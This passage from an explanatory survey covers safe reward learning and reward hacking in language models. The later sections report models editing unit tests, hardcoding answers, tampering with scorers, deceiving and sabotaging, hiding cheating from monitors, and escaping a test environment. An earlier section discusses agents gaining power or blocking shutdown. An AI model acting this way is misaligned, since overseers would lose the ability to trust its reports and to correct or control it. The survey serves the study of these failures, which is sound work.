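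Their other main result is that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

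These results need several assumptions:

- The agent's set of world-models includes the true one, and its set of mentor-models includes the mentor's real policy.
- Every reward the agent actually receives is above some fixed positive number.
- For the safety result, the set of world-models covers a whole class of computational complexity, and recognising the event is easy enough for models in that class.

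Cohen and Hutter do not bound how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and their method is practical only for very simple sets of models. They also compare the agent with a mentor starting from the agent's current situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent can meet this kind of guarantee despite earlier mistakes. For example, an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit may do as well as a mentor would from there.

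### Learning from a mentor before it is too late

Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees try everything and recover from their mistakes. This fails if one untried action leads to permanent high reward and another to permanent low reward, because the agent can't tell which is which without trying them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

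The first result is a proof that asking a mentor only rarely is not enough to avoid catastrophe in general. Suppose situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 sections, and in each section one of two actions is safe, with no pattern from section to section. The other action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000. An agent that takes a million steps and asks the mentor 100 questions has to guess almost everywhere. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, even though the mentor always chooses the safe action.

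The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for ordinary online learning, and if advice carries over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues express the second condition as

|payoff of the right action in x − payoff in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each possible policy and raises the relative weight of those that match the mentor's answers. It queries the mentor at random times, and also when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. As the number of steps grows, its chance of survival approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it queries the mentor approaches zero.

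This agent never observes its payoffs, so it doesn't have to choose between candidate rewards or put them on a common scale. The guarantee holds for every payoff function that meets the condition on similar situations. However, the agent may need to keep asking questions for a very long time. After a million steps, the bound on the share of steps with a question is 10 percent if one number describes the situation and 72 percent if ten are needed, ignoring constants and logarithms.

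The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where some changes are permanent and nobody can reset the agent. Plaut and colleagues again prove that the agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks questions both approach zero. The mentor in this comparison starts from the same place as the agent but acts independently, so an early disaster still counts against the agent.

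Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent without a mentor that can either act or abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and no information. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. They assume that similar situations have similar rewards. Their algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting there once the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its average regret per step approaches zero if situations keep coming from one fixed distribution.

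They also prove that caution fails when every situation is unfamiliar, using two candidate rewards much like those in the garden. In each of 1,000 steps, acting earns a reward of 1 under the first candidate and −999 under the second. An agent that never acts misses out on a total reward of 1,000 if the first candidate is right, and an agent that acts even once loses at least 999 if the second is right. No algorithm can avoid both losses without outside information.

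### When keeping options open means seeking power

In the café, the robot preserved its options by waiting at the counter until Alice answered. An agent with more options than that might keep them open by gathering money or by making sure that nobody can switch it off. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, makes this objection precise. It defines an agent's power in state s as

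POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V_R(s) − R(s)],

where V_R(s) is the best return available from s under reward R, and the average runs over the candidate rewards. Power is thus the average ability to achieve whatever goal turns out to be right. With this definition, the thesis gives an exact form to Turner and colleagues' trade-off for an agent that learns the true reward at a random time t. The expected return of the agent's policy, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

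(1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^i · R̄(s_i)] + E[γ^(t+1) · POWER(s_t)],

where R̄ is the average candidate reward and the sum runs from step 0 to step t. So the option value that the agent preserves is its own power. If R̄ is the same in every state, which can happen when the candidates cancel each other out, the agent's best policy is simply to maximise the second term.

For example, suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent that has shut down can only stay off, so its power is 0.5. An agent that can move to any of nine states and stay there has a power of 0.9, because the highest of the nine rewards averages 0.9.

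A separate theorem in the thesis concerns agents that already have a fixed reward function and maximize their long-run average reward. For any reward function, if we shuffle which states receive which rewards, avoiding a given final state, such as "off", is better than ending up there in at least half of the shuffles where the two outcomes differ in average reward. For example, if the agent can settle in any of ten states with ten different rewards, and one of those states is "off", then "off" is best in only one shuffle in ten.

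One reply is that the power in the first result serves the true reward, because the correction always arrives and the agent always accepts it. The theorem assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the correction arrives. Turner warns that a real agent might block the correction, or wander too far away for people to reach it. But an agent that is uncertain about the reward would lose by doing so. With nine states to choose from, it can expect a reward of 0.9 after a correction and only 0.5 if it never learns which state is best. It therefore has a reason to remain open to correction, but it loses that reason once it becomes confident in a wrong reward.

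The theorem about shuffled rewards is too narrow to establish the objection. It covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and designers don't pick reward functions by shuffling. Turner acknowledges these limits, and a later chapter extends the argument to many non-optimal decision rules and to cases where only some rewards are plausible.

A designer can also discourage an agent from gaining power directly. The original attainable-utility penalty does this by counting gains in ability. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same probability as in their safety result, their agent assigns no value to an unprecedented event as a means to reward. If no agent has ever disabled its off switch, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably assigns no such value to disabling its own.

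It is also unclear how often an agent's power comes at other people's expense. Turner says that no formal account yet explains when power-seeking agents disempower others. He also cites experiments in which agents that maximised people's control over their environment were helpful, which suggests protecting other people's options instead of the agent's own.

### Weighing other people's futures

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds a term to the agent's reward when it finishes its task. The agent has a probability distribution over value functions, which describe how well others could do from the state it leaves behind. In one example, the agent plays with a doll and must then leave it somewhere for others, who enter through different doors. Three versions of the term lead to different choices.

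| What the agent counts | Value of final state s, from starting state s₀ | Where it leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected future value | Σ P(V)·V(s) | Close to most of the others |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s) | As close as possible to whoever is furthest away |
| Losses only | Σ P(V)·min(V(s), V(s₀)) | Where it was, since moving it would make things worse for one of them |

A weight sets how much the agent counts others compared with itself. The researchers tested this weight in a small grid where two agents each had to build a box and both needed the only key. The two agents worked at the same time, so the first agent counted the second agent's rewards as they occurred.

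| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | Its return | Second agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| From 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so the first agent will return it even if it puts very little weight on the second agent's reward. If that weight is above 1, the first agent gives up 8 of its own reward to raise the second agent's by 8, and the total stays at −58.

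Larger weights can lead to strange behaviour. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crosses someone's garden, and the owner loses 20 whenever anyone walks through it. With no weight on the owner, the agent crosses the garden, and with a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer route.

A weight of 10 has the same effect as multiplying the owner's rewards by ten, so weighting raises the problem of scale again. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that it may be hard to find weights that correct for this. They also leave open how an agent would learn a realistic distribution over other people's value functions.

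## Reward hacking in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Cautious planning needs several candidate rewards to compare, but developers train most language models on only one. A developer chooses a program that scores answers, then trains the model to raise its score. The model may become very good at raising the score before anyone finds out where it differs from what the developer wants.

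### What serves as the reward

The scoring programs come in three main kinds, which Wang and colleagues compare.

| Kind of reward | Where the score comes from | How a model can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | A reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers | An authoritative tone or neat formatting, which people tended to approve |
| AI feedback | Another language model, acting as judge | The judge's own biases and blind spots |
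| Verifiable reward | An automatic check, such as a unit test or a known final answer | Anything that passes the check, however the model got there |

With human or AI feedback, the developer usually subtracts a KL penalty from the score to keep the model close to a reference policy.

Suppose a developer wants a model to repair a function that sorts dates, and a unit test checks the function on three lists. The model could repair the function, write code that recognises the three lists and returns the expected answers, or edit the test. All three earn full reward. Wang and colleagues use the term compression for this mapping of very different behaviours to the same score. Training then favours whichever behaviour is easiest to produce. They hypothesise, but have not measured, that stronger models will move from surface tricks, such as longer answers and flattery, to invented reasoning, then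 to manipulating the judge, and finally to altering the tests or tools around the task.

Training of this kind lacks most of the six properties a reward learner needs. It treats the score as the objective rather than as evidence about the objective, so lists that the test leaves out have no effect on training. While the scoring program stays fixed, further training optimises the model more without adding information about what the developer wanted. Errors in the assumed link between people's choices and their preferences carry over into the score. If two sources of feedback conflict, the developer typically adds or averages them, which hides the disagreement. Training produces no posterior over rewards, so the model cannot act on uncertainty about the reward. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves, but it applies equally whether or not the score is sound.

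The remaining property, that a learner should not influence what it is taught, holds in part. A model's answers can't change a frozen reward model, but the model can change what counts as success if it can edit the test or if the developer later retrains the reward model on those answers.

### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model optimises a learned reward. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90 percent of the labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

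They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged: it generates n answers and the proxy picks one. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted well:

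- Best-of-n: gold score = d·(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The starting model scores 0. The invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25 illustrate the shape of the first curve.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
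| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Under the best-of-n formula, the whole gain disappears when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, whatever the constants, and under the formula for reinforcement learning the multiple is about 7.4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000.

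Ordinary noise in the proxy would not produce such a fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then an answer 4 points above average on the proxy is on average 2 points better in quality, and an answer 6 points above is on average 3 points better. The proxy overstates the improvement, but quality still rises. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse among the answers that optimisation finds. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because strong optimisation pushes a model towards answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

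Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend heavily on their training settings.

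Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence in both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This fits poorly with the traffic experiments of Pan and colleagues, where larger networks found the harmful strategy and smaller ones didn't. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and their models only wrote answers and had no test to edit.

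The gold score is itself a proxy. The experiment measures how far the scores of two reward models diverge when one is optimised against, and it does not capture what both models miss about people. The gold model also always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, whereas human raters would be less consistent.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning has come from training on verifiable rewards. This setup has no second reward model to plot a curve with, so researchers have instead counted how often models cheat.

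*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation group METR, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. METR found that the models understood their behaviour went against users' intentions, and that they disavowed cheating when asked.

Much of reward learning aims to infer the true reward, but a model that can describe the true reward correctly may still pursue the proxy if its training rewarded the proxy. Better inference about what people want would not fix this by itself, because the model also has to act on what it infers.

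Training can teach a model to cheat even when it rarely tries to. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task honestly in 2 percent of attempts and passes by editing the test in another 1 percent. A third of the rewarded attempts are then cheats, and training makes them more likely along with the honest solutions. If the task is impossible, every rewarded attempt is a cheat. Developers therefore have to design training tasks carefully, as NIST, the US standards agency, points out. Testers can also detect cheating by altering a benchmark so that nobody can solve it honestly, because any passing score must then come from cheating.

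Later tests found reward hacking in many models. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, working out the answer from nearby metadata or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

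### Whether cheating spreads

A developer can repair a single faulty test that a model has learned to exploit, but the harm is much greater if the model learns something more general. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a study of this question that Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to engage in deception and sabotage.

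Strictly forbidding cheating in the prompt, the obvious remedy, made sabotage and lying more likely. One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban learns to break rules as well as to use the trick. This fits an earlier experiment, described on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became malicious in general, recommending theft and violence to people who wanted money. A model did not become malicious when the user asked for the same kind of code for a cybersecurity class. So what a model learns from training seems to depend on what the behaviour means in context as well as on the behaviour itself.

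Evidence of spread also comes from outside Anthropic. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning OpenAI models on examples of cheating that did only minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28 to 78 percent. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 percent. The effect was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. However, the models learned from examples rather than reinforcement learning, and all the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so generalising from minor to serious harm was easier than it would be in practice.

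Anthropic's next study suggested the opposite. Cheating on tests had drawn public attention in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) revisits the incident. In August, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they named Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, including ones with faulty tests.

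According to Astral Codex Ten, Hacker Opus cheated on benchmarks in dozens of ways. On tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet when someone urged it to "go rogue". The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible in its environment.

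In one study cheating led to general misconduct, and in the other the misconduct stayed mostly within situations that looked like tests. The starting points may explain some of the difference. A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has had little training in how to behave, while Hacker Opus was a version of Claude. Another possible explanation, from Astral Codex Ten, is that the model treats cheating a grader as part of getting through training and so has no reason to see itself as a villain.

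The blog also reports two related proposals. The writer Nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, from the pursuit of a goal over multiple steps, and suspects that only reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from graders who apply looser criteria, whom it can only flatter. He thinks models correctly classify people as the second kind, and so misbehave towards them in subtler ways. No dedicated experiment like Anthropic's supports either proposal.

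Even if misconduct stays within graded situations, those are common outside laboratories. A coding agent works in a repository full of tests, and a customer-service agent may have a satisfaction score in its instructions. Anyone who wants a model like Hacker Opus to misbehave can also tell it that its work is being graded.

### How often current models cheat

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security. Its reward-hacking benchmark reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.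 In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
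| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Training a strong model does not inevitably make it cheat often. The cheating rate fell from 14.1 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences in these rates mean little because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

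The rates also depend on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built CheatBench after its researchers noticed agents taking shortcuts on freelance projects. An agent might, for example, use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11 percent for Opus 5.5, the lowest of any model, compared with 75 percent for Gemini and 78 percent for Grok. Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok on both benchmarks, but its rate on one is nearly three times its rate on the other, so neither figure gives the chance that a model will cheat on a new task.

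TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan, which argues that the target cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each model had 50 opportunities a day and cheated at its benchmark rate, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about twice in a five-day week, Opus 5.5 about twice a day, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 31 times a day.

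### What a low rate shows about the learned objective

A low rate is good evidence that a model behaves well in situations like those in the benchmark. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it unlikely that a model has memorised the right response. A low rate is much weaker evidence of why the model behaves well.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Its behaviour in training could not have revealed the mistake. Similarly, good behaviour doesn't reveal the objective of a model that never edits the date-sorting test, since at least three objectives would explain that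 behaviour.

| What the model has learned to pursue | On a benchmark that checks for cheating | At work, with a faulty test and nobody checking |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Repairs the function | Repairs the function |
| A passing test, unless someone may notice the cheating | Repairs the function | Edits the test |
| A passing test, without the tricks that training penalised | Repairs the function | Uses a new trick |

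This is the problem of identifiability again, and more runs of the same benchmark do not solve it. Suppose a test-seeking model would cheat in 5 percent of runs and a model that pursues the user's goals would never cheat. A hundred runs without cheating would then favour the second explanation by about 169 to 1. But if the test-seeking model recognises the benchmark and never cheats on it, no number of clean runs can distinguish the two explanations.

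Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models may learn during training to evade the monitors meant to catch them. If a developer penalises every cheat a monitor detects, the measured cheating rate falls whether the model has stopped cheating or has started hiding it. The rate also falls if the developer repairs the faulty training tasks, because the model then has fewer chances to learn to cheat. Readers can't tell from the published rate which of these happened.

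Changing what the model believes about its situation is more informative. If the model changes its behavior when it believes that different behavior will earn reward, it was probably pursuing reward. Højmark and colleagues base their measure on such contrasting beliefs. The visible grader in the Hacker Opus tests similarly exposed behavior that ordinary requests had not.

The rate of cheating also doesn't measure most of the failure that Gao and colleagues studied. A model that never cheats on a test can still write answers whose reward model scores overstate how much they help the reader. Gray Swan measures sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, in a separate benchmark.
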